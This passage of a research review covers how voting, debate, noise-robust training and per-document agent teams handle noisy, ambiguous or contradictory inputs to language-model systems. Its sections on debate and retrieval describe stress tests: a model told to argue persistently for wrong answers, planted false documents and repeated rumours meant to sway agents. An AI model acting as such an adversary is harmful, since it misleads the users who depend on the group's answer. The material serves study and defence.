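Random variation also inflates the attack success rate. Even if noise has no effect on the two-answer model that is right 60% of the time, the model answers at random, so it will get 40% of the questions it first answered correctly wrong on the second run. The attack success rate will then be 0.40. With 25 votes, the rate falls to 0.15, although the group is no more resistant to noise than before. Comparing two clean runs would show how many flips come from chance. Iannillo and colleagues used a similar control when they ran their fault injector with the faults switched off, but Alavi and colleagues describe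 no such control. The gap in accuracy does not have this problem, so it is the better guide to whether voting cancels noise.

### Other tasks and mixed groups

All of this evidence comes from groups that each used a single small model to solve mathematics problems in English. Noise may do more harm in mathematics than in other tasks. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that typing errors reduced accuracy more on tasks that need reasoning, such as arithmetic problems, than on judging whether one sentence follows from another. On that simpler task, Qwen models scored nearly the same with a 10% rate of typing errors as without. Larger models generally scored higher across the tests, but typing errors reduced their accuracy too.

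Models also differ in ways that size and clean accuracy do not predict. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on identifying what a user wants from a short request. Among models with reasonable clean scores, typing errors did the most harm, while missing punctuation made almost no difference. Qwen2-7B had the best clean score, at 71.8%, but lost nearly nine times as many points to typing errors as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B. In *LANTERN* (2026), typing errors consistently lowered accuracy on MMLU, but on MMLU-Pro, a related set of questions, two small Gemma 2 models scored slightly higher with typing errors than without them.

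These differences are a reason to try groups of different models. If a misspelling changes the most common answer of one model but not of two others, a vote among the three can still be right, whereas a vote among 25 copies of the affected model would fail. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, studied deliberate attacks rather than typing errors, and attributes a committee's gain to its mix of models when one member is too weak to meet the jury theorem's conditions.

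However, with 25 votes on misspelled GSM8K problems, Qwen3-14B reached 84% and Mistral only 48%, so a group that gives them equal votes could easily do worse than Qwen3-14B alone. A mixed group helps only if its models fail on different questions, which can't be determined from their separate average scores.

### Training the model on noisy tasks

A developer can also try to raise p by making each attempt better, rather than outvoting the errors. Alavi and colleagues suggest training on human typing errors. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried a related approach, NoisyAgent, on single agents that use tools and talk to a simulated customer.

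Their method is a form of reinforcement learning. The agent attempts each task many times, another model scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. In some attempts, a language model adds noise to the conversation or the tool responses, such as vague requests and failed tool calls. The kinds of noise are much the same as in Wang and colleagues' *AgentNoiseBench*, and the task again stays solvable.

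Training starts with clean attempts only. The software then tracks the gap in success rate between clean and noisy attempts at the same tasks. When the gap falls below 5 percentage points, the software makes the noise harder and adds it to more attempts, up to half of the total.

The scoring also needs an adjustment, because noisy attempts succeed less often. Chen and colleagues compare each attempt only with others of its kind:

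advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If 8 of 10 clean attempts and 3 of 10 noisy attempts succeed, every success in a single pool has an advantage of about 0.9. With separate groups, a clean success has an advantage of 0.5 and a noisy one about 1.5, so the agent learns more from the rarer noisy success.

The researchers trained two Qwen3 models to compare NoisyAgent with GSPO, the reinforcement learning method it builds on. They ran GSPO on clean tasks only. They tested the models in six domains, three from τ²-Bench (retail, airline and telecom service) and three from VitaBench (food delivery, in-store services and travel). The noisy versions came from *AgentNoiseBench*. The table shows average success rates in per cent.

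| Model and training | Clean test | Noisy test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 19.3 | 14.9 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, clean training | 28.6 | 22.1 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, noisy training | 29.9 | 25.9 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, no extra training | 28.7 | 21.5 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, clean training | 35.9 | 27.5 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, noisy training | 37.7 | 32.1 | 5.6 |

Like voting, clean training raised both the clean and noisy scores but left the gap between them as wide as before, or wider. Noisy training narrowed the gap without lowering scores on clean tasks. The mixture of clean and noisy attempts was essential. On the food-delivery tasks, the smaller model scored 21.5% under noise after the full method, 16.0% after clean training and 13.3% when every training attempt was noisy, barely above the untrained model's 11.8%. Raising the noise gradually mattered less, adding 1.5 points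 over a fixed level.

In one retail task, a customer asked to return a keyboard and a mouse while the tools gave intermittent errors. The model without extra training gathered all the details, then began recommending desk lamps and never submitted the return. The model trained with noise submitted both returns. In 78% of the 23 retail tasks where only the noise-trained model succeeded, the other model similarly collected the right information but failed to act on it. Because that other model had no extra training, some of the improvement may come from practice at the tasks rather than from the noise.

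Two features of the experiment favour the method. According to the appendix, the training tasks came from the same benchmarks as the test tasks. This was also true for the clean-trained models, so it doesn't explain the difference between them and the noise-trained models, but it leaves open how well the skill would carry over to new tasks. The training noise also closely resembled the test noise, and several researchers worked on both projects. The results show that agents can learn to cope with familiar kinds of disturbance, but not that an agent trained on failed tool calls would cope with misspellings, which the training noise didn't include.

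Training also requires computation up front. Each run took three to five days on 32 graphics processors for the smaller model or 64 for the larger one, after which a single agent handles each task. A vote among 25 copies needs no training, but it requires 25 answers to every question.

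## Does debate between agents correct a bad input or spread it?

Unlike voting, debate lets an agent point out that the others have misread the question, but it also lets a mistaken agent persuade them to abandon a correct answer.

None of the experiments below deliberately added typos, contradictions or outdated data to the questions. In most of them, agents debated clean questions, so the results show how agents respond to a peer's mistake but not how often a bad input causes one.

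### One round of debate

Many researchers use a procedure that Yilun Du and colleagues introduced in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). In the version used by Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, it has four steps:

1. Each agent receives the question and writes an answer with its reasoning, without seeing the others.
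2. The software sends each agent the question again, along with the agent's own last answer and those of the other agents. If the answers are too long, another model call summarises them.
3. Each agent treats the other answers as advice and writes an updated answer.
4. The software repeats steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, here two, and takes a majority vote.

Suppose three agents review Banco Norte and only one notices that the internal note contradicts itself on capital. In the next round, the other two can read its remark and check it against the same note. But a summary may leave the remark out, or the agent may drop it after reading two confident reviews that do not mention the problem.

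Du and colleagues reported that debate made answers more accurate. In their arithmetic test, three agents debating for two rounds raised accuracy from about 70% to 95% (described in Kota, 2026, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*). Sometimes two models that had each answered wrongly reached the right answer together.

Research on debate then grew quickly, but most of it used one design. Motger and colleagues found that agents usually read each other's full text and decide by vote, and that researchers chose this design by convention without systematically comparing it with others. Most of the results below concern that design.

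### Why similar agents settle on the majority view

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, model what an agent writes after reading the others. They assume that it first infers a "concept" θ, meaning the idea behind the question, and then writes a reply that fits the concept. For the phrase "that buffer" in the Banco Norte file, the possible concepts are the capital buffer and the liquidity buffer. The probability of a new reply is then proportional to

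Σ P(reply | θ) × P(question | θ) × P(θ) × Π P(earlier reply | θ)

where the sum runs over all concepts and the product over all replies from the last round. Without the product, the formula describes what the agent would write on its own. The product is the pull of the group.

For example, suppose the question alone makes the right reading four times as likely as the wrong one, and each reply based on the wrong reading is three times as probable under that reading as under the right one. One such reply reduces the odds of the right reading from 4:1 to 4:3. A second reduces them to 4:9, so the agent now favours the wrong reading. The formula counts each reply as separate evidence, even if both came from copies of one model that made the same mistake.

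Estornell and Liu prove three results from this model. As the number of identical agents grows, the chance that another round changes the most likely concept approaches zero. As the number of similar replies grows, they outweigh both the dissenting replies and the question itself. The more agents share a misconception, the lower the expected accuracy at the end of the debate. The first two results concern very large numbers of agents or replies, so a developer cannot use them to estimate how strong the effect is among three or five agents.

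These misconceptions come from training data, which different models often share. A misspelling that every copy of a model misreads in the same way should have a similar effect, although the study did not test this.

They also propose ways to reduce the majority's influence, such as passing on only the replies that differ most from each other, and report better results on four sets of questions. Another of their methods keeps the replies closest in meaning to the question. This could backfire if the question is faulty, because a reply that challenges the question may be less similar to it than one that accepts it.

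### Does debate raise the average agent's accuracy?

A debate that ends in a vote can improve answers through the exchange between agents, the vote, or both. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue that the exchange alone does not change an agent's expected accuracy.

In their model, an agent assigns a weight to each possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, including itself. Suppose three agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so that each is right 60% of the time. Once they have read all three answers, the total weight is 8:

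| Right answers in the first round | Probability | Each agent's new chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |

The new chances, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 60% because the agents, on average, give right and wrong answers in proportion to their existing beliefs. This makes the process a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present one.

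The majority vote's accuracy falls slightly, from 64.8% on the first answers to 64.2% after one round of debate, because all three agents then rely on the same three answers. If a defective question lowers each agent's starting chance of being right to 40%, the agents' average accuracy stays at 40% after debate. On average, debate in this model neither corrects a bad input nor worsens its effect, though a single debate can do either.

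The argument assumes that the agents start with the same beliefs and count answers without judging the reasons behind them. If agents give sound reasons more weight than bad ones, debate can raise accuracy. Choi and colleagues got better results when they changed the procedure to give correct answers more influence.

They also compared debate against voting, using five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions. The table shows percentage accuracy for some of these sets, with every agent reading all the others' answers.

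| Model and questions | One agent | Debate, 2 rounds | Debate, 5 rounds | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 67.0 | 99.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | 78.7 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, common sense | 81.5 | 85.7 | 84.3 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all seven sets | 72.1 | 73.8 | 70.5 | 76.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 73.2 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 89.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, common sense | 67.7 | 72.7 | 70.0 | 78.0 |
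| Llama-3.1-8B, all seven sets | 62.0 | 69.3 | 67.6 | 72.4 |

Qwen's arithmetic result is the opposite of what Du and colleagues found. The theory explains part of the loss, because once agents have copied each other, a vote among them is little more accurate than one agent's answer, which was right 81% of the time. It does not explain the further fall to 67%, so the exchange itself seems to have lowered accuracy on these problems.

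With Qwen, debate beat voting by one to three points on medicine and common sense. It also led on formal logic, but those scores are consistent with a set of 126 questions, and if so, the lead is two questions.

### Answers that change for better and for worse

Wynn and colleagues tested debate in groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using samples of 100 questions from CommonsenseQA, MMLU and GSM8K and five random seeds per test. The group's vote was less accurate after debate than before in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and task, although several of the differences are smaller than the standard errors.

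Much of the drop in accuracy came from weak agents. In a group of one Llama agent and two Mistral agents, debate lowered accuracy on MMLU from 40% to 28%. On CommonsenseQA, debate lowered every group's score. On GSM8K, it raised six of the ten scores, including from 88.4% to 92.8% for a group of one GPT agent and two Llama agents. A group with one agent of each model gained 5.6 points on MMLU but still scored only 63.4%, compared with 82.6% for GPT-4o-mini alone.

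Across all rounds, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues also told agents they would earn a payoff for being correct, to discourage them from agreeing just to agree, but this did not significantly reduce changes from right to wrong.

An agent that changes its answer in a debate might have changed it anyway when asked a second time. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) controls for this. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. The study then used 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, giving 5,200 pairs of one agent and one question. Each agent answered again under three separate conditions, starting from the same first answer each time: alone, after seeing the other agents' answers, and after seeing their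 answers and reasoning.

Agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 47% when they saw the others' answers and 51% when they also saw the reasoning. Hao and colleagues count a change as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when alone and switched to another agent's answer after seeing it. Agents conformed in 960 (29%) of the 3,277 cases where they had kept their answer when alone. The table shows how the changes affected accuracy.

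| When the agent changed its answer | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When reconsidering alone | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Not alone, but after seeing others' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only after also seeing their reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 |

So conformity corrected slightly more answers than it made wrong, while the changes that required reasoning did slightly more harm than good. However, this comparison does not fully separate conformity from chance, because about 12% of the changes made after agents saw only the others' answers were to an answer that no other agent had given. The control's results also depend on the wording of the prompt. On another set of questions, GPT-4o changed 9% of its answers when told just to answer again and 17% when told to reconsider.

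Reading each other's reasoning made the group's majority vote no more accurate than having each agent reconsider alone. Over all 4,900 questions, the vote was right 76.2% of the time at first and 77.4% after either method. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning turned 107 wrong group answers right and 107 right ones wrong, and it used 57% more tokens.

Of the agents that were wrong and did not change their answer when alone, 49% had no peer in the debate with the right answer. In a separate experiment, Hao and colleagues chose the answers of an agent's four peers. The agent was right 5.6% of the time when no peer had the right answer, 14.0% when one did, 61.2% when two did and 89.2% when three did.

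Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the difference between a shared and a local defect. If a bad document misleads one agent in five, the other four can probably correct that agent. If it misleads four, the fifth will seldom convince them, and if it misleads all five, none has the right answer to argue for. However, the experiment controlled the peers' answers, not the documents behind them, and an agent that can show the others a newer filing may do better than one that can only state a different answer.

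A bad input may also become more convincing when an agent explains it. One test used 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead in them. A single peer gave each model a wrong answer, sometimes with a plausible explanation. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time without an explanation and 87% of the time with a plausible one. The rates were 20% and 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 23% and 54% for Qwen3-Plus. Adding an explanation also made the message longer, so length may account for some of the effect.

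Hao and colleagues told the agents most likely to follow others to think independently. This reduced good changes of answer as well as bad ones, with no detectable gain in accuracy, so the instruction is not enough on its own. To improve accuracy, the software would need some way to tell which answers are right.

### What one different or unreliable model does to a group

When copies of one model all get a question wrong, a different model might supply the right answer. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 262 hard competition math problems. It compared groups of three copies of Llama-3.1-70B with groups in which gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, replaced one copy. In some of the mixed groups gpt-oss-120b tried to answer correctly, and in others it argued for a wrong answer. Each debate lasted five rounds.

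| Third member | Answers revised in the first exchange | Revisions that ended wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another Llama | 12% | 89% | 42% |
| Honest gpt-oss-120b | 42% | 35% | 71% |
| Unreliable gpt-oss-120b | 44% | 90% | 22% |

The figures exclude the unreliable member's own answers. A revision "ended wrong" if the new answer was wrong, even if the old one was too, so the 89% is not the share of revisions that abandoned a right answer.

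An honest newcomer of a different kind of model helped a great deal here, but possibly because it was better at mathematics. The test included no honest newcomer of a different kind but equal ability, so it can't show whether the difference in kind or the difference in ability mattered. The gains were smaller with other models. For GPT-4.1 on the same problems, the honest newcomer lowered the share of revisions that ended wrong from 74% to 59%, and the unreliable one raised it to 76%.

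With the unreliable model, agents in Nilayam and colleagues' study revised their answers far more often. Harmful revisions rose from 11% to about 40% of all answers, and final accuracy fell by 20 points. The researchers still describe the damage mainly as the loss of the gain that an honest model would have brought, because the share of revisions that ended wrong rose by only one point, from 89% to 90%.

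The choice of measure changes the advice to developers. Nilayam and colleagues calculate how likely a new member would have to be to turn out unreliable before adding it does more harm than good:

break-even probability = gain from an honest member ÷ (gain from an honest member + loss from an unreliable one)

The ratio is 98% (53.9 ÷ 54.8) when calculated from the share of revisions that ended wrong, and 59% (29 ÷ 49) when calculated from final accuracy. The second figure is more useful to a developer who cares about the final answer, though it is likely to differ for other models and tasks.

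An honest model of a different kind also helped when the group already had an unreliable member. The researchers counted how often at least one honest agent ended up wrong on problems that all the honest agents had got right at first. This happened on 14% of problems with three honest Llamas, on 31% when one Llama was unreliable, and on 6% when gpt-oss-120b then replaced one of the two honest Llamas. The 6% is partly due to gpt-oss-120b keeping its own right answers, since it was one of the two honest agents counted.

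An agent that has read an outdated file argues for a false figure, as the unreliable member does. Unlike that member, it has not been told to keep doing so, and it may change its answer when another agent cites a newer filing.

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that, without signed messages, a group can guarantee agreement only if fewer than a third of its members are faulty, so a group of three cannot tolerate even one faulty member. The proof covers faulty members that tell different things to different recipients. The software in an ordinary debate prevents this by sending every agent the same text.

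Nilayam and colleagues mention work by Jo and Park (2025) and Zheng and colleagues (2026) that applies fault-tolerant agreement to language models, either by giving trusted agents more weight or by requiring a threshold of agreement. Such methods protect a group when a minority of its agents are bad, but not when every agent has read the same bad document.

### Voting and deliberation on prediction markets

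Kota had three models decide the outcomes of 1,189 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a prediction market that pays traders according to whether an event happened. For each question, all three models read the same packet of up to ten search results. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing shared defects, because some packets were incomplete or out of date, although Kota did not damage them.

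One question was whether the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, had passed a certain level between March 2025 and January 2026. The packet contained only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. All three models wrongly answered no because they found no report that the index had passed the level. A vote or a debate is unlikely to fix this error, since no agent had the later figures. The models also had to answer yes or no, so they could not reply that the evidence was too old.

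A majority vote among three models was right on 82.9% of the questions, compared with 82.4% for the best single model. Weighting the votes by the models' stated confidence raised accuracy to 83.4%. A vote should have reached about 91% if the models had made their mistakes independently, but they tended to fail on the same questions. When the models read each other's reasoning once before a final vote, accuracy was 76.1%.

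Kota attributes this fall to confident models that talked others out of right answers, but the counts do not support that explanation. Only 88 individual answers changed during deliberation, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. That net loss of two answers cannot explain why voting got 80 more questions right than deliberation did, out of the 1,170 that both systems settled.

The gap must have arisen before the agents read each other's answers, because when all three first answers agreed, they were right 88.3% of the time in the voting run and 80.2% in the deliberation run. The deliberation run used its own prompts, which may have led to worse first answers. Whatever the cause, the comparison is weak evidence against deliberation.

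The voting results do show that disagreement is a useful warning. When the three models agreed, they were right 88.3% of the time, and when they split two to one, the majority was right only 57.8% of the time. When they agreed with high stated confidence, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. Kota proposes settling those questions automatically and sending the rest to a person. Relying on agreement alone is risky, because the models also agreed on the S&P 500 question and were wrong.

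### Starting a debate only when the first answers call for it

Debate is most likely to help when agents disagree and one of them is right. Verma, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *SELENE*, built a system at Amazon that starts a debate only if the first answers give it a reason to. The software calculates two numbers:

D = average over all pairs of agents of (1 − similarity of their answers and reasoning)

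M = average over all agents of |stated confidence − the model's own probability for its answer|

If either number exceeds a threshold, the agents debate until a round fails to bring them closer together. Otherwise the software sends the answers straight to a model that acts as judge.

Verma and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4-turbo on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and CosmosQA, which tests common sense about everyday situations. It skipped 58% of the debates on BoolQ and 43% on CosmosQA. In total, it used 1.9 times as many tokens as a single agent, while CFMAD, an earlier system that debates every question, used 3.7 times as many.

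Its accuracy was slightly higher than CFMAD's, at 84.9% against 83.8% on BoolQ and 75.5% against 74.3% on CosmosQA. A vote over repeated attempts by one model reached 80.8% and 70.0%. Debate did better here than in most of the results above, perhaps because a judge compares the arguments at the end.

The rule for skipping a debate has two weaknesses when the input is bad. First, if a misleading document leads every agent to the same wrong answer, and each agent has well-founded confidence in its own reading, D and M are both low and no debate takes place. Second, M is also low when every agent openly doubts its answer and the model's own probability is low. Verma and colleagues recognise that this signals shared uncertainty, but their rule still skips the debate if the answers are similar. Agents that all noticed the contradictory note on Banco Norte and doubted their rating might therefore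 never discuss it. A developer could fix this second weakness by adding a check for low confidence.

Verma and colleagues also varied an input, but only the judge's. After a debate, the judge scores each answer three times, with the evidence reworded or partly left out each time. On BoolQ, the consistency of its scores rose from 0.84 to 0.93, where 1 means that they do not vary. As printed, the formula is a plain average of an answer's three scores, although the researchers say that it gives more weight to stable scores. Averaging can still reduce the effect of wording on the judge's scores, but it would not expose an outdated figure.

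## What happens when documents contradict each other or the question is ambiguous?

Many systems answer questions by retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. These documents often disagree. One may be wrong, or each may correctly answer a different meaning of an ambiguous question.

Suppose a user asks what year Michael Jordan was born, and the search finds two documents. One gives 1963 for Michael Jeffrey Jordan, the basketball player, and the other gives 1956 for Michael Irwin Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley. The question is ambiguous, so a good reply gives both years and says which man each belongs to. A system that picked one year would leave out a correct answer, perhaps the one the user wanted.

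Now suppose the second document is another biography of the basketball player and gives his birth year as 1998. He was born in only one year, so a good reply gives 1963 alone, because listing both years would include a false one.

Software that compares only the birth years in two documents cannot tell whether the documents contradict each other or describe different people, because the years differ in both cases. The conflict detector in *ConflictRAG* (2026) found conflicts in about 68% of the questions in AmbigQA, a set built from ambiguous questions. To separate the two cases, an aggregator needs to know whom each answer is about. If the agents reply "Michael Jeffrey Jordan, 1963" instead of "1963", the aggregator can group the answers by person and then check for disagreement within each group. This is harder when a document gives only the name "Michael Jordan".

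Sometimes documents contradict each other and nothing in them shows which to believe, as with the two descriptions of Banco Norte's capital. A good reply then reports the disagreement or declines to answer. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) describes software that answers directly when the evidence is consistent, explains the disagreement when the conflict matters, and abstains when the documents cannot support an answer.

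### A test that mixes ambiguity and false documents

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) built RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions. They took ambiguous questions from an earlier set, AmbigDocs, and kept one to three right answers for each. A web search supplied one to three supporting documents per answer, cut into passages of up to 100 words. The researchers then added up to two false documents, made by replacing the right answer in a retrieved passage with a plausible wrong one, and up to two irrelevant or low-quality passages.

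On average, a question has 2.2 right answers and 5.53 documents, of which 3.84 support a right answer, 0.61 are false and 1.08 are irrelevant. That average means at least 39% of the questions must have no false documents. Some right answers also have more supporting documents than others, so a system that picks the answer with the most documents will favour the famous Michael Jordan over the professor.

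A reply counts as correct only if it includes every right answer and no answer that appears only in a false document. A reply that listed 1963 and 1998 and warned that the sources disagree would probably fail, so RAMDocs does not reward a system for reporting a conflict it cannot resolve. RAMDocs does allow several answers, whereas the prompt in *RAG-Stress* (2026), another test of how models use documents, asks for one answer and forbids listing candidates, so a model could not name both Jordans even if it recognised the ambiguity.

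### One agent for each document

Wang and colleagues also designed MADAM-RAG, a team in which each agent receives one document. All the agents are copies of the same model. In the first round, each agent reads the question and its own document, then writes an answer and an explanation. The aggregator, another model call, reads these replies and writes a list of correct answers with its reasons. Each agent then receives the aggregator's summary and may revise its answer. In symbols, agent i's reply in round t is

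rᵢ(t) = L(q, dᵢ, y(t−1), e(t−1))

where L is the model, q the question, dᵢ the agent's document, and y and e the aggregator's previous answer and explanation. The process stops when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds. With 5.5 documents, three rounds take about 20 model calls.

The researchers compared this team with three other methods. In the first, the model answered from memory without documents. In the second, it received all the documents in a single call. In the third, Astute RAG, it wrote down what it remembered, grouped these notes and the documents into consistent clusters, and answered from the most reliable cluster. The researchers tested the methods on RAMDocs, AmbigDocs and the part of FaithEval in which documents conflict but each question has only one right answer. The table gives the percentage of correct replies.

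| Model | Method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No documents | 26.7 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| | All documents in one call | 27.3 | 54.2 | 32.6 |
| | Astute RAG | 37.1 | 46.8 | 31.8 |
| | MADAM-RAG | 43.1 | 58.2 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | No documents | 26.4 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| | All documents in one call | 38.5 | 41.2 | 20.6 |
| | Astute RAG | 44.6 | 39.8 | 20.8 |
| | MADAM-RAG | 57.7 | 52.7 | 26.4 |
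| GPT-4o-mini | No documents | 31.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| | All documents in one call | 21.0 | 51.5 | 25.0 |
| | Astute RAG | 34.0 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| | MADAM-RAG | 38.5 | 63.0 | 28.0 |

MADAM-RAG came first in all nine comparisons, but its lead was much smaller on RAMDocs than on the sets with only one kind of conflict. On RAMDocs with Llama, it beat the single call by 1.8 points, or nine questions out of 500, which could be chance. With GPT-4o-mini it led by three points. That would be six questions if the sample was 200, as the scores suggest, since all of them are multiples of half a point. The lead was clear only with Qwen, at 5.8 points. MADAM-RAG also used many more model calls than the single-call method, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether a vote over 20 single calls would do as well.

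Astute RAG is meant for conflicts with one right answer, so it selects one reliable cluster. This helped on FaithEval, which has that kind of conflict. On AmbigDocs, where there are several right answers, it did worse than the single call with every model. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 15%, compared with 51.5% for the single call.

### What the aggregator and the extra rounds contribute

Wang and colleagues then tested the system with parts removed, using Llama as the model. Without the aggregator, the software joined all the agents' answers together. On FaithEval, the full system's accuracy rose from 37.8% after one round to 43.1% after three. Without the aggregator, accuracy after three rounds was 19 points lower, at about 24%. The paper gives 30.0% for one round without the aggregator, but the other reported gains imply 3.0%. The lower figure is also more plausible, because a joined list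 usually includes the false answer, so the strict scoring marks it wrong.

A single pass by the aggregator therefore produced most of the improvement, and the debate added about five points. On RAMDocs the extra rounds helped even less. The share of the system's answers that were correct rose only from 67.4% to 68.6%, while the share of right answers that it found tended to fall slightly. The experiment shows that the agents' answers need to be filtered, but not whether a language model does this better than a simpler rule would.

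Another experiment used 200 questions with two right answers and no false documents. One answer always had one supporting document, and the other had one to three. As the imbalance grew, the single call's accuracy fell by up to 8%, and MADAM-RAG's fell less. An agent with the only document about the professor still reports the professor's birth year, however many documents describe the basketball player.

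False documents were harder to handle. The researchers took 200 questions with two right answers, each supported by one document, and added one to three documents supporting the same wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 46% for both the single call and Astute RAG. MADAM-RAG's accuracy also fell but remained the highest regardless of how many false documents were added.

### When agents stand in for documents

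In a single-call system, the model reads the true and false documents together. MADAM-RAG gives each agent one document, so a false document directly reaches only one agent, and the others have better information with which to challenge it. But if three websites copy one mistaken article, three agents will defend the same error, and their evidence will look independent even though it comes from one source. Agents also tend to follow the majority of their peers, as in the debates described earlier.

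Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, defines the problem precisely. In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as many. Bara calls a new report an "epistemic Sybil" when it adds no information to the reports that the system already has:

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

Here Θ is the truth, R is the existing reports, Z is the new report, and I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much Z reveals about Θ to someone who already has R. Bara proves that software that sees only the reports cannot, in general, tell repetition from independent confirmation, because both can produce identical reports.

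In more than 20,000 calls, Bara's experiment had language model agents read artificial documents and report on them. An aggregator then estimated a range for the true value, treating every report as independent. With one report, the range contained the true value 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same source, that fell to 26%, because the range was far too narrow. The problem disappeared when the number of separate sources rose to 16 with the number of reports held fixed.

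Removing reports with similar wording is a weak remedy. A program for detecting duplicates responded strongly when Bara changed the wording, but hardly at all when the number of underlying sources changed fourfold. A better one is to discount related reports. In a simple statistical model, m reports whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth

m ÷ (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent reports. Three articles with a correlation of 0.7 are worth 1.25, and no number of such articles is worth more than 1.43. To use the formula, however, a developer has to estimate the correlation, and knowing that the articles share a source is not enough to do so.

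Letting a judge read the original material may not stop agents from accepting rumours. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents shared a feed of evidence and accepted rumours more than half the time, both under majority voting and under review by a judge with access to that material. The study recommends recording which evidence supports a conclusion and which connections an agent added. Instructions about sources can also have a small downside. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites a finding that statements about sources reduced the influence of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 log-odds. Starting from even odds, a reduction of 0.12 is about three percentage points.

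### Evidence other than agreement

An aggregator that should not decide by majority can consider who published a document, when it appeared and whether its contents are consistent with each other. MADAM-RAG's instructions have no separate field for the source or date, so the aggregator receives this information only if it appears in the passage and the agent repeats it.

They also neglect consistency. Wang and colleagues give the aggregator a worked example about Michael Jordan, in which it rejects 1998 as his birth year because another agent's document gives 1963. That disagreement alone is no reason to prefer 1963. A fourth agent provides a better reason by reporting that Jordan won a college championship in 1982 and joined the National Basketball Association in 1984, which nobody born in 1998 could have done. In the example, however, the aggregator dismisses this reply as useless because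 it contains no birth year.

When documents conflict, models respond to the source of each claim. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, so the models could not rely on memory. They measured how much the probability of an answer changed when they named a source for each fact. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. But repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. Further training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

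When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models still usually chose one of the two facts, even when no source favoured either one. Qwen2.5-32B gave the option an average probability of 59%, and OLMo-2-32B only 0.2%. Source labels need checking before they are used to settle a conflict, because *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives evidence even when nothing confirms that the evidence came from it.

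When an old document contradicts a new one, the sensible reply gives the current figure and mentions the older one only if the user might need it.

Documents can contradict each other as a group even when every pair is consistent, which makes the contradiction harder to detect. Suppose one document gives Banco Norte's capital ratio as 10.8%, a second gives its recovery trigger as 11%, and a third says the bank is above its trigger. Any two of these statements could be true together, but not all three. If each agent reads only one document, only the aggregator could detect the contradiction.

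*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proposes QXR, a method for removing contradictions from a set of claims. A language model judges whether a group of claims is consistent. If it is not, the software repeatedly splits the group to find a smallest set of conflicting claims, then deletes as few claims as it can to break every conflict it has found. In tests on RAMDocs passages, each example had 30 claims and ten conflicts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 82% of the valid claims when it tried to remove the contradictions in a single call and 95% with QXR, but the share of kept claims that were valid fell from 91% to 86%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, QXR kept slightly more valid claims than a single call but did a little worse overall.

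Deleting the fewest claims needed to resolve a contradiction can amount to a majority vote. If three copied documents give 1998 and one gives 1963, the smallest deletion removes 1963. He et al. suggest making claims from less reliable or outdated sources easier to delete, and they warn that a consistent set of claims can still be false.

### Later tests of the one-document design

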